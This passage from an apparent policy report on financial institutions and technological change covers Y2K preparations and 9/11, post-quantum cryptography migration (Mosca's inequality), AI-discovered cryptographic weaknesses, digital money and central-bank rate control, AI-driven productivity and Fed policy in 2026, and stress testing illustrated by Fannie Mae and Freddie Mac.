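Most of the witnesses had a stake in the answer. Thomas had run a consulting firm's year 2000 services, Kelley and the Senate committee were assessing work they had promoted, and Quiggin was defending a prediction. Quiggin's most useful point is that few people inside an organisation had a reason to ask whether a cheaper programme would do. An official who spent too much could always say that the spending had worked, while one who spent too little risked blame, and in some countries a lawsuit, for any failure. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of the costs and benefits afterwards.

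### What carried over to September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed offices and telephone lines at the centre of the American financial system. Many banks could not send payments, and banks waiting for that money held back their own payments. The number of transfers over Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments, fell by more than 40% that day. Ferguson, by then the Fed's vice-chairman, was the only member of its board available in Washington. That morning the Fed announced that it was open and ready to lend. On 12 September it lent banks about $46 billion, more than two hundred times the previous month's daily average.

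Preparations for the year 2000 helped the financial system withstand the September 11 attacks, according to Ferguson (2003), in *September 11, the Federal Reserve, and the Financial System*. Ferguson (2002) gives a fuller account in *Implications of 9/11 for the Financial Services Sector*. Institutions had updated and tested their contingency plans and backup sites less than two years earlier, and staff still remembered the procedures and followed them. Ferguson had led much of the year 2000 work, so he was not a disinterested witness, but others support parts of his account. Rae Zimmerman of New York University found that spare capacity installed for the year 2000 had helped New York's transport and telephone services (MIT News, 2002).

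Pack's *An unexpected benefit from the Y2K IT scare* quotes an account of how the Y2K preparations were used on September 11, 2001. Banks had pledged collateral to the Fed during the Y2K planning, and most of them borrowed against it that night without waiting for the usual checks. Key staff carried two mobile phones from different providers, loaded with the same contacts. The account is second-hand but consistent with other sources. The Special Liquidity Facility had required banks to pledge collateral beforehand, and English's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* describes bankers who could not reach Fedwire reading out their payments to New York Fed staff by phone, often on their own mobiles.

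The plans also had serious gaps. Some firms could not get to their backup sites, and others found that the sites ran older software than their main offices. Many had wrongly assumed that they could move key staff. The Bank of New York, one of two banks that settled trades in government bonds, had trouble with its connections all week and at one point was reportedly $100 billion behind on its payments. Lacker (2003), in *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001*, adds that American banks were in good health at the time. Their health, which was not a result of contingency planning, allowed the Fed to lend freely without worrying much about which borrowers might fail.

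The general parts of the year 2000 preparations were useful in September 2001, namely the pledged collateral, trained staff, spare equipment and lists of telephone numbers. The corrected dates made no difference. Quiggin, who thinks most of the spending was wasted, would have preferred more of it to go to general preparation.

### Mosca's inequality

Public-key encryption allows two computers with no previous contact to agree on a secret key over an open line and to check each other's identity. It relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but no one knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product when they are as large as those in use. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could recover them quickly. The same method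 breaks the elliptic-curve systems that protect most web traffic and many payments.

An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca therefore proposed a test, usually written x + y > z. Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the institution needs to replace its encryption, and z is the number of years until someone has a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. If x plus y is greater than z, some of the data will be exposed.

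Suppose a bank starts replacing its encryption in 2026 and finishes eight years later, in 2034, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2041. Customer records that must stay secret for ten years will still be sensitive in 2041 if the bank sends them in 2031 or later. The bank will send records under the old encryption until 2034, so three years of traffic are at risk. The same figure comes from adding the ten years of secrecy to the eight years of replacement and subtracting the fifteen years until the computer arrives.

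| Data | Years it must stay secret (x) | x + y | Exposed if the machine comes in 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment order | close to 0 | 8 | none |
| Customer records | 10 | 18 | sent between 2031 and 2034 |
| Intelligence sources | 25 | 33 | sent between 2016 and 2034 |

For the intelligence sources, the difference is eighteen years, ten of which have already passed. No programme can protect messages sent in those ten years if an adversary recorded them. The contents of a payment order matter for only a few days, so the risk is forgery, which the bank can prevent by replacing its digital signatures before a quantum computer can break them.

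The inequality is a stricter version of the rule that a trigger must come before the change by at least the lead time. For long-lived secrets, the warning would have to come x + y years before the machine arrives. The arrival itself would be too late to serve as a trigger, and a government that built such a machine might keep it secret. "Fix on failure" does not work here either, because victims might not notice the failure, as with the hospital tests, and encrypting a message again does not protect a copy that an adversary already has.

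### How long until such a machine

The inequality's weakness is that it treats z as a known number. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some basic public-key system by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has since surveyed specialists each year with Mosca's help. Their average estimate of the chance within ten years was 19% to 34% in 2024, depending on how the researchers interpreted the answers, and 28% to 49% in 2025.

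These are opinions about something that has never happened, and specialists have an interest in their field seeming important. The engineering estimates are easier to check. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish researcher Martin Ekerå calculated that a machine would need 20 million quantum bits, or qubits, of realistic quality to break a standard 2,048-bit key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 would be enough to break a common elliptic-curve key in minutes, and Google set a target of 2029 for its own migration.

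The number of qubits required fell about twentyfold in six years because of better algorithms and error correction. A planner who tracked only the number of qubits in laboratories would have missed this, much as analysts who relied only on uranium surveys misjudged the date of the Soviet atomic bomb.

### Standards and deadlines

Institutions could not start replacing their encryption in earnest until replacements were available. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for proposals in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, a process that took up eight years of the time institutions had to prepare. One standard is for agreeing on keys and two are for digital signatures. All three run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

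In a draft plan of November 2024, NIST proposed to discourage the most common current key sizes after 2030 and to forbid all the vulnerable methods in its standards after 2035. The NSA, which sets the rules for American military and intelligence systems, published requirements with earlier deadlines in 2022. New equipment for those systems must support the new algorithms from January 2027, and most kinds of system must use them exclusively by dates between 2030 and 2033. British and European authorities have also settled on 2035 for most systems, with earlier dates for the most important ones.

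These deadlines are administrative, and 2035 is not an estimate of when a quantum computer able to break current encryption will arrive. If one arrived in 2033, an institution could meet every deadline and still be too late. The deadlines do give auditors a date to check, as the year 2000 did without anyone having to set one. Thomas concluded that audit rules had been among the most effective ways of getting company directors to act on the year 2000 problem.

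In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the American government's civilian systems to the new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The government spent roughly $8.5 billion preparing for the year 2000, or about $16 billion in 2024 prices, including spending by the Defense Department. Both jobs begin with an inventory, which many organisations found the hardest part in the 1990s. Thomas once asked the technology directors of sixty departments in a large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident they could. Encryption is harder to find than dates because much of it is inside products supplied by other companies.

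### Banks and central banks

Central banks have started with experiments. In 2023 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, worked with the central banks of France and Germany to send test payment messages between Paris and Frankfurt over a link protected by the new algorithms. A second phase tried the new digital signatures on transfers of the kind that European central banks make between accounts. One practical difficulty is that payment systems have fixed message formats and tight time limits, and the new signatures are much larger. A signature under the main new standard takes up about 3,300 bytes at the middle security level, compared with 256 for a common older one.

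A BIS paper set out a roadmap for the financial system in July 2025, and the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published another in January 2026. The G7 group suggested that institutions move their critical systems by about 2030 to 2032 and the rest by 2035. Its roadmap starts with an inventory, followed by migration and then testing, the same order as the Fed's programme in the 1990s. However, it is non-binding guidance, whereas the Fed's examiners visited banks in 1999 to check whether they had finished.

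Progress has been fastest where a few companies control both ends of the connection. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used the new method of agreeing on keys. Most of those users had done nothing themselves, because Google, Apple and other browser makers had sent the change to hundreds of millions of people in software updates. Standard year-2000 corrections had reached Jamaica in a similar way. The new method protects messages that are recorded now from being decrypted later by a quantum computer.

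Digital signatures were far behind, because every certificate, card terminal and piece of signing hardware that relies on them has to change. Quiggin's question about waiting for other people's repairs applies here too. A small bank that buys its software can sensibly let its suppliers do most of the work, provided it asks them for dates. But waiting carries a risk that it did not carry in the 1990s, because each year of delay gives an adversary more messages to store.

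### Weaknesses found by AI

A better mathematical method on ordinary computers could also break encryption, including the new kind, and this can happen suddenly. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE, a candidate in its competition, for further study. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind SIKE for eleven years, but before the end of the month two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, published an attack that broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core.

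In 2026 AI models began to do such work. On 16 October Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had solved a small but old puzzle about the elliptic curves in American standards. The NSA had supplied the "seed" numbers used to generate the curves without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a back door. In under half an hour the model worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a back door much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

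Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography. According to the news site Digg, *The New York Times* reported early in December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

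Unlike the quantum threat, this one does not depend on anyone building a machine. Institutions could not track progress towards an attack by counting qubits, and an attack could be usable on the day someone finds it. In Mosca's terms, z could be very short, and institutions would have little evidence of its length. The weakness might also be in the replacement, in which case a bank that had migrated early would have to migrate again. This danger is separate from the better-known one that AI will help criminals break into banks through ordinary software faults.

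Cryptographers already have some protection against a failed algorithm. A system can combine an old method and a new one so that an attacker must break both, as most browsers now do when they agree on keys. In 2025 NIST chose a second method of agreeing on keys, HQC, because it relies on different mathematics from the first. HQC is a backstop, like the Fed's options. Engineers can also build systems so that staff can change the algorithm without rewriting the software. Few programs from the 1960s let staff change how dates were handled in this way.

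The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Secrecy gives the owners of a vulnerable system time to repair it only if someone tells them about the weakness. A bank that has not been told cannot know which of its algorithms is weak, but it can list where it uses each one, and it will need the same list for the quantum migration.

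## Monetary policy when technology may change the economy

Fixing date errors and replacing encryption keep a central bank's systems running, but new technology can also affect its main task, setting interest rates to keep inflation low and employment high. A new kind of money could weaken the bank's control over interest rates. A change in productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, could alter which interest rate is right, and official statistics may not show the change for years.

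### Money without the central bank

In the mid-1990s companies began to issue electronic money, which people could store on a plastic card or a computer and spend like cash. The BIS's *Implications for central banks of the development of electronic money* (1996) covers the security of these schemes, their legal status, monetary policy, and seigniorage, the income a central bank earns because its banknotes pay no interest. A central bank that has issued $100 billion of notes and holds bonds paying 5% earns $5 billion a year, which it would lose if everyone switched from its notes to private electronic money.

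Losing control of interest rates would have been more serious. Banks pay one another with reserves, the balances in their accounts at the central bank. In the 1990s the Federal Reserve steered the overnight interest rate by buying or selling government bonds, which added or removed small amounts of reserves. These amounts were tiny compared with the markets they moved. Benjamin Friedman explained in *The Future of Monetary Policy* (1999) that such small changes worked because banks had to have reserves and the central bank was the only supplier.

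Friedman, a Harvard economist, saw several trends eroding this monopoly. People were holding less of their money in banks, so banks needed fewer reserves. Insurers, pension funds and other non-banks, which needed no reserves, were doing more of the lending. Banks were also finding ways to settle payments among themselves with less central-bank money. In his subtitle, Friedman asked whether the central bank would become an army with only a signal corps, able to announce an interest rate but not to enforce it.

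### Woodford's channel

In *Monetary Policy in a World Without Money* (2000), the economist Michael Woodford argued that a central bank could still enforce its interest rate even if demand for its money almost entirely disappeared, which he granted might happen. In his view, it only has to control one short-term rate, and it can do so with a "channel" system like those then used in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

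In a channel system, the central bank lends overnight to any bank at a little above its target rate and pays a little below the target on deposits. Suppose the target is 5%, the lending rate 5.25% and the deposit rate 4.75%. No bank will borrow from another at 5.5%, because the central bank charges less, or lend at 4.5%, because the central bank pays more on deposits. A bank that doesn't know whether it will end the day with too little money or too much loses a quarter of a point either way compared with trading at the target, so the market rate settles near the middle. To raise the market rate by half a point, the central bank raises both of its own rates by the same amount. This works the same way whether banks hold $50 billion of reserves or $50 million.

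A central bank can enforce an interest rate like this because it pays the interest in money it creates, whereas a private company would have to earn that money. But Woodford's argument requires people to keep setting prices and borrowing in the national currency. Friedman replied that the central bank might keep control of its own rate while the rates that matter to households and companies moved away from it. That is a real danger if citizens abandon the national currency, but much less of one if they only replace banknotes with cards.

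### How the Fed lost its old method

Most electronic money schemes of the 1990s failed. DigiCash, a pioneer of anonymous digital payments, went bankrupt in 1998, and the Mondex cash card, which banks tested in the English town of Swindon in 1995, never spread widely. Most customers already had bank cards that worked well enough. The exceptions, such as Hong Kong's Octopus card for public transport, stored ordinary currency and did not compete with it.

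The Fed did lose its old way of controlling interest rates, but this happened because banks had too many reserves. During the 2008 financial crisis, it lent so much and bought so many assets that banks' reserves rose from their usual level of about $10 billion to about $800 billion by the end of the year. Adding or removing a few billion no longer had any effect on the overnight rate. The Fed switched to paying interest on reserves, which puts a floor under the market rate much as the lower side of Woodford's channel does.

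Congress had authorised interest payments on bank reserves in 2006, with effect from 2011, to stop banks from wasting effort on avoiding reserves that earned nothing. In October 2008 it only had to bring the date forward. The measure was already written and proved useful in an emergency it was not designed for, as did the emergency law that British officials drafted after their influenza exercise.

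At first, some lenders in the overnight market, including the big government-sponsored mortgage companies, lent at rates below the floor because they could not earn interest at the Fed. The Fed later set up a facility for such institutions.

This method still works. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, the overnight rate had stayed steady relative to the rate the Fed pays on reserves. The committee, which sets American interest rates, raised its target that month. In October, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said that financial conditions had since tightened for some businesses and households (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*).

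### Libra and the digital currencies

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a basket of national currencies and government debt. Facebook already had more than two billion users, so Libra could have spread much faster than the cards of the 1990s. It would also have had its own unit of value, and no national interest rate would have applied to people who priced goods and borrowed in that unit. Finance ministers objected, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal withdrew within months. The project shrank, changed its name to Diem, and sold its assets in 2022.

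Libra's main effect was to make many central banks start or speed up work on their own digital currencies. A central bank digital currency is an electronic form of cash that people can hold as a direct claim on the central bank. China and Sweden had begun their projects before Libra. The Bahamas launched a digital currency in 2020, Nigeria in 2021 and Jamaica in 2022, but few people have used them. Under its current timetable, the European Central Bank could issue a digital euro in 2029 if the EU passes the necessary law. That would be ten years after Libra's announcement alarmed the bank and seven years after Diem ended. The project makes sense as a safeguard against dependence on foreign payment companies, but it would have come far too late as a response to Libra.

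The United States went the other way. In January 2025 President Donald Trump barred federal agencies from developing a digital currency, and in July Congress passed a law to regulate stablecoins, which are private digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, nearly always one dollar. By the end of 2025 there were about $300 billion of stablecoins, compared with some $18 trillion of deposits in American banks.

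Dollar stablecoins do little to weaken the Fed, because their holders still measure value in dollars and their issuers keep much of the backing in short-term US government debt, whose yield follows the Fed's rate. They are a greater threat to other central banks. Someone in a country with high inflation can now hold dollars on a phone without a foreign bank account, and if enough people do so, their central bank will be setting interest rates for a currency few of them use. Friedman's warning may therefore prove right in some countries, but the competition would come from the dollar rather than from stateless money.

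### The slowdown that the Fed missed

To decide where to set interest rates, a central bank needs to estimate how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. The output gap is the difference between actual output and that limit. When output is below the limit, lower interest rates can create jobs without much inflation. Nobody can observe the limit directly, and estimates of it depend heavily on how fast productivity is growing.

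The Taylor rule, a formula the economist John Taylor published in 1993, shows how much the gap matters. It sets the interest rate by adding inflation, the neutral real rate (the rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows the economy), half of the amount by which inflation exceeds the target, and half of the output gap. Suppose inflation is 6%, the target and the neutral rate are both 2%, and officials believe output is 4% below its limit. The rule gives 6 + 2 + 2 − 2, or 8%. If output is really only 2% below its limit, the rate should have been 9%, so misjudging the gap by two points shifts the rate by one point.

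The Fed made a much larger mistake of this kind in the 1970s. American productivity growth fell from nearly 3% a year between the late 1940s and 1973 to about 1.5% afterward. Officials kept assuming a rate close to the old one, and they also overestimated how far unemployment could safely fall. Errors in a growth rate accumulate, so overestimating productivity growth by 1.5 points a year for four years makes the economy's capacity look about 6% larger than it is. The Taylor rule then gives an interest rate three points too low.

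Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, collected the estimates of spare capacity that officials had used in the 1970s, before they were revised. Judged by the revised figures, the Fed seems to have tolerated inflation carelessly. But its interest rates look much more like those a sensible rule would have prescribed given the original estimates, which showed a great deal of spare capacity that did not exist.

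Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman for most of the decade, gave a different explanation. Brookings' *New Challenges for Central Bankers* describes a September 1979 lecture in which Burns argued that only drastic action, which would have eliminated many jobs, could have slowed inflation, and that most central bankers were unwilling to risk the political backlash. Six days after the lecture, Paul Volcker, the second chairman after Burns, announced such action.

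Burns had an interest in presenting the problem as one that nobody in his position could have solved. But the two explanations are compatible, since an official who dreads causing unemployment will readily believe an estimate showing plenty of spare capacity. Better statistics would have removed that justification but not the fear of causing unemployment. The misjudgement also does not explain why officials took so long to correct it, because inflation kept rising, which was evidence that the economy had less spare capacity than they thought.

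### Greenspan in 1996

In 1996 the official figures understated productivity growth, showing it at about 1% a year. Unemployment had fallen to just over 5%, lower than most economists thought the economy could sustain, and the Fed's staff expected inflation to rise. Several members of the Fed's rate-setting committee wanted higher interest rates, and two of them, governors Janet Yellen and Laurence Meyer, went to the chairman, Alan Greenspan, to say so.

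Greenspan did not believe the productivity figures. His reasoning began with unit labour costs, the wages a company pays for each unit it produces. These grow at roughly the rate of wage growth minus the rate of productivity growth. If wages rise by 4% and productivity by 1%, unit labour costs rise by about 3%. If productivity instead rises by 2.5%, they rise by only about 1.5%.

Suppose a company sells a product for $100, spends $70 on labour and $20 on other things, and makes a profit of $10. The next year, its prices and other costs rise by 2%, and wages rise by 4%.

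| Productivity growth | Price | Labour cost | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $102.00 | $72.10 | $20.40 | $9.50 |
| 2.5% | $102.00 | $71.05 | $20.40 | $10.55 |

American companies were reporting rising profits without faster price increases, although the official productivity figures implied that profits should have been shrinking. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan inferred that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed. He asked the Fed's staff to break the figures down by industry, and they found that productivity in some service industries had apparently been falling for years. This was hard to believe, because those businesses had been buying computers throughout. In September 1996 the Federal Open Market Committee left its interest rate target at 5.25%.

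Greenspan was right about productivity. It grew at well over 2% a year for the rest of the decade, and in 1999 the government revised its older figures upwards when it began to count software as an investment. Unemployment fell to 4% by 2000 while underlying inflation stayed below 2%.

Greenspan was also lucky, because several things would have kept inflation low even without faster productivity growth. Oil was very cheap in 1998, the strong dollar and the Asian financial crisis held down import prices, and employers' health insurance costs grew slowly for a few years. Greenspan himself had suggested that wage rises were also modest because workers were afraid of losing their jobs.

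The decision was also more modest than its reputation, since Greenspan resisted a rate increase but did not cut rates in response to the productivity surge. The Fed raised its rate slightly in March 1997, cut it in the autumn of 1998 because of a financial crisis, and raised it to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. By then Greenspan was arguing that faster productivity growth could justify higher interest rates, because it made people feel richer and spend more before the additional goods were available.

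In 1996 Greenspan guessed that productivity was growing faster than the latest figures showed. The Fed had made the same guess in the 1970s and been wrong. Greenspan's guess had independent support from profits and prices, which had been evidence against the Fed's guess in the 1970s, when inflation was rising and profits were poor.

### The bubble

The main criticism of the policy concerns share prices. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, roughly quadrupled between September 1996 and March 2000, then lost almost 80% of its value. Greenspan had told the committee at the September 1996 meeting that he recognised a bubble problem in the stock market.

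The Fed's 1996 decision not to raise interest rates deserves little of the blame for the dot-com crash. An increase of a quarter or half a percentage point would hardly have deterred investors who expected to double their money, and most of the Nasdaq's rise came after the rate cuts of late 1998, which the Fed was slow to reverse. The 2001 recession that followed the crash was mild. The Fed's enthusiasm for the new economy deserves more of the blame. Greenspan was right that technology had raised productivity, but investors could take his view as support for prices that only much greater profits would have justified. A central bank that announces a technological discontinuity may encourage people to speculate on it.

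### Whether AI justifies lower rates

Warsh made a similar argument about AI before becoming Fed chairman. In December 2025 he suggested that companies' use of AI would bring an exceptional wave of productivity growth (Mena and Towfighi, *Trump’s Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*, 2026). If AI lowers companies' costs, the economy can grow faster without inflation, and the Fed could set lower rates than its usual models recommend. Trump, who wanted lower rates, nominated him in January.

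Some officials already at the Fed were partly sympathetic. Axios' *Some Fed officials argued to keep interest rates on hold* (2025) reports that in December several mentioned faster productivity growth, possibly due to AI. BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split* (2026) reports that the January minutes record both hopes that a productivity boom would lower inflation and worries about the financial risks of AI investment.

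Two Federal Reserve governors accepted in February 2026 that AI might raise productivity but disputed that this would justify lower interest rates. Philip Jefferson, the vice-chairman, and Michael Barr argued that a lasting rise in productivity growth could raise the neutral rate, as Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) reports. Companies would want to borrow more to invest, and households expecting higher incomes would save less. Both changes push up the interest rate at which saving matches borrowing. Barr said in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (2026) that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

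The Taylor rule shows why economists who agree about AI can disagree about interest rates. Suppose inflation is 3%, the neutral rate is 2% and there is no output gap, so the rule gives 5.5%. AI then raises the neutral rate by one point. If AI has also reduced inflation to 2%, the rule gives 5%, and the Fed can cut rates by half a point. If the investment boom has come before the cheaper goods and inflation is still 3%, the rule gives 6.5%, and the Fed would have to raise rates by a point. Warsh's original case depends on inflation falling to 2% while the neutral rate stays at 2%, so that the rule gives 4%.

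So far, AI's effect on demand has come before its effect on productivity. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* (2026), the president of the St. Louis Fed, a self-described optimist about AI, found the productivity data inconclusive but the demand pressures real, citing data centres, electricity, memory chips, and households spending more because their AI shares had risen. In June most of the Fed's rate-setting committee described scenarios in which AI demand, the conflict in the Middle East or tariffs kept inflation high, and almost all thought higher rates would then probably be needed, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026). By September the Fed's staff listed higher prices for consumer technology, a result of the AI building boom, among the main reasons why inflation had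 risen, alongside tariffs and energy. The columnist Jonathan Levin argues in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026) that AI is adding to inflation now, while the idea that it will lower inflation is a long-run bet.

Warsh did not act on that bet in office. At his confirmation hearing he said that the country's growth potential was rising (Warsh, 2026, *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh*). But in August, at the Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, he said that inflation was too high and should be the Fed's main concern. *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026) puts inflation at 3.7% over twelve months and 4.1% over the latest six. Prices had risen by more than 3% in a year for 54% of the goods and services in the index, compared with an average of 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. In September the committee voted 12–0 to raise its rate for the first time since July 2023.

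### Greenspan's test in 2026

Some of what Greenspan noticed in 1996 reappeared in 2026. Profits of the large companies in the S&P 500 had grown by more than 20% in a year, and their margins were unusually high. Wages were growing by a little over 3%. If productivity was growing by 2% a year, close to its long-run average, unit labour costs were rising by little more than 1%.

But in 1996 the puzzle was that inflation was low, and in 2026 it was not.

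| | September 1996 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | just over 5% | 4.1% (August) |
| Underlying inflation | about 2% | 3.4% (August) |
| Fed's rate after the meeting | 5.25% | 3.75% to 4% |
| Rate minus underlying inflation | about 3.25 points | about 0.5 points |

Policymakers cannot tell from high profits alone whether productivity has risen or strong demand is letting companies charge more. Greenspan could tell the difference because prices were not accelerating. The real interest rate was also much higher when he declined to tighten, and policy was already fairly tight. His decision is therefore a poor precedent for cutting rates when the real rate is close to zero.

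The slow growth of labour costs supports part of Warsh's case, because it suggests that a wage-price spiral was not driving inflation. The effects of tariffs and energy prices on inflation may fade without higher interest rates. Many officials took that view in June and expected inflation to start falling, but by September it had risen slightly.

The Taylor rule gives a rough idea of how much unseen capacity AI would have to provide to justify the September rate. With a neutral rate of 1%, about what Fed officials assume for the long run, underlying inflation of 3.4% and no output gap, the rule gives 5.1%, compared with an actual rate of about 3.9%. For the rule to match the actual rate, output would have to be about 2.4% below potential. If AI added a full point a year to productivity growth, and demand did not rise with it, creating that much spare capacity would take more than two years.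 Warsh said in August that he thought the labour market was consistent with full employment, which leaves little room for a gap. He also said that nobody understood the economy precisely enough to rely on such a rule, and that officials can only infer the supply side. The Fed's record in the 1970s supports that warning, which applies equally to a belief that AI has created room for lower rates.

The committee kept its rate unchanged in October, but some members wanted another increase, and a few who supported holding called the decision "a close call", according to minutes quoted in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026). By 18 November, traders thought a December increase was almost certain.

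### Preparing to read the next change

Since June 2026 the Fed has prepared for a productivity change mainly by asking for advice. After his first meeting as chairman, Warsh set up five task forces, including one on productivity and jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). They were to recommend improvements by the end of the year, though he has warned that some may be late. He has said their recommendations would not affect current interest rate decisions. The Fed is thus separating forecasts from decisions more clearly than it did in the 1970s, when it based policy directly on an optimistic estimate of capacity.

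The task force has an official who can act on its answer, an advantage the expert panels of the 1950s also had. Like some of those panels, it has members with a stake in the subject. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of its leaders, invests in AI companies, and the economist Chad Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. Andreessen's public forecast has nevertheless been cautious. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference on 16 November that regulation would keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing, so national productivity might hardly accelerate. At the same event Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive.

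Both claims could be true. If software engineers make up 2% of a country's labour costs and each becomes five times as productive, the same output needs 1.6% less labour, which is a one-time gain. A large lasting increase in national growth would require many other kinds of work to speed up, or a faster flow of new inventions. In his own speech that day, Warsh said that AI might speed up the generation of ideas itself. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that he also gave more attention than before to the dangers, including job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investment disappoints. He did not mention inflation. Fed staff have begun to work through scenarios for AI's effects.

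The committee will also devote one of its eight yearly meetings to long-term strategy from 2027, and two from 2028, with no vote on interest rates at those meetings. That gives officials time to discuss AI, but the Fed has not set a trigger for deciding that the productivity change has arrived. Warsh dislikes promising in advance how policy will respond, because such promises can make officials slow to change course, as they arguably did when inflation rose in 2021. A trigger based on official productivity figures would also be unreliable, because the government may revise them years later. The evidence Greenspan used arrives sooner. If profits stayed high and wages kept growing at 3% while inflation fell back towards 2% without help from cheaper energy or lower tariffs, the case that the economy has hidden capacity would be much stronger than it was in the autumn of 2026.

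## Stress tests and scenario analysis

A stress test calculates how an institution would fare under a specified severe shock. Supervisors can work out what would happen to a bank if share prices collapsed, or if companies in a shrinking industry stopped repaying their loans, even though the Federal Reserve may not know for years whether AI has increased what the economy can produce. The shock comes from a scenario, which is a description of a possible future. Planners outside banking often use scenarios without calculating the effects on an institution. The best-documented stress tests dealt with house prices, recessions and wars, so they are evidence about the method but not about technological discontinuities.

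### From a recession to a capital ratio

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold all its assets at their recorded values and repaid all its debts. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors. Supervisors judge whether a bank has enough by dividing its capital by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less than their full value.

Suppose a bank has lent $60 billion to home buyers and $40 billion to companies. If mortgages count at half their value and company loans in full, its risk-weighted assets are $70 billion, and capital of $8.4 billion gives it a ratio of 12%. The tester first writes a scenario, such as unemployment rising from 4% to 10% and house prices falling by 30%. The tester then uses a loss model, a set of equations fitted to past loans, to predict how many borrowers would default. Suppose the prediction is 5% of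 home buyers and 12% of companies over two years, and the bank loses 40% of each bad mortgage and half of each bad company loan. Finally, the tester estimates the bank's earnings over those two years and sets them against the losses.

| Item | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage losses | 60 × 5% × 40% | −1.2 |
| Company loan losses | 40 × 12% × 50% | −2.4 |
| Income after running costs | estimate | +1.5 |
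| Change in capital | | −2.1 |
| Capital after two years | 8.4 − 2.1 | 6.3 |

Ignoring tax, dividends and any change in lending, the ratio falls to 6.3 ÷ 70, or 9%. The bank passes if the supervisor requires 7%, but if the requirement were 10%, it would have to raise capital, cut its dividends or lend less.

The loss model can matter as much as the scenario. If 20% of home buyers default instead of 5%, the bank loses another $3.6 billion and its capital ratio falls to 3.9%. An American regulator made an error of about this size.

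### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee home loans made by American lenders, and in mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and told it to base part of their capital requirement on a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy credit losses and large changes in interest rates, plus 30% for management and operational failures.

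The law also specified how severe the credit losses should be. OFHEO had to find the worst recent losses in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the country's population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and used the path of house prices in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993.

The rule took almost a decade to develop and came into force in 2002. That year Fannie Mae published a paper in which the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that companies meeting the standard ran an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it applied, including the spring of 2008, when house prices were already falling. On 6 September 2008 the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually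 put in $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the stress test that the regulator OFHEO used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, and ran the test with its errors corrected. One error was that OFHEO had fitted its loss model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it as the mortgage market changed. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were about sixteen times as likely. Actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted.

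The second error was a mild scenario. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise slightly for ten quarters and then fall 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%. The delay before the fall may have mattered more than its size, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

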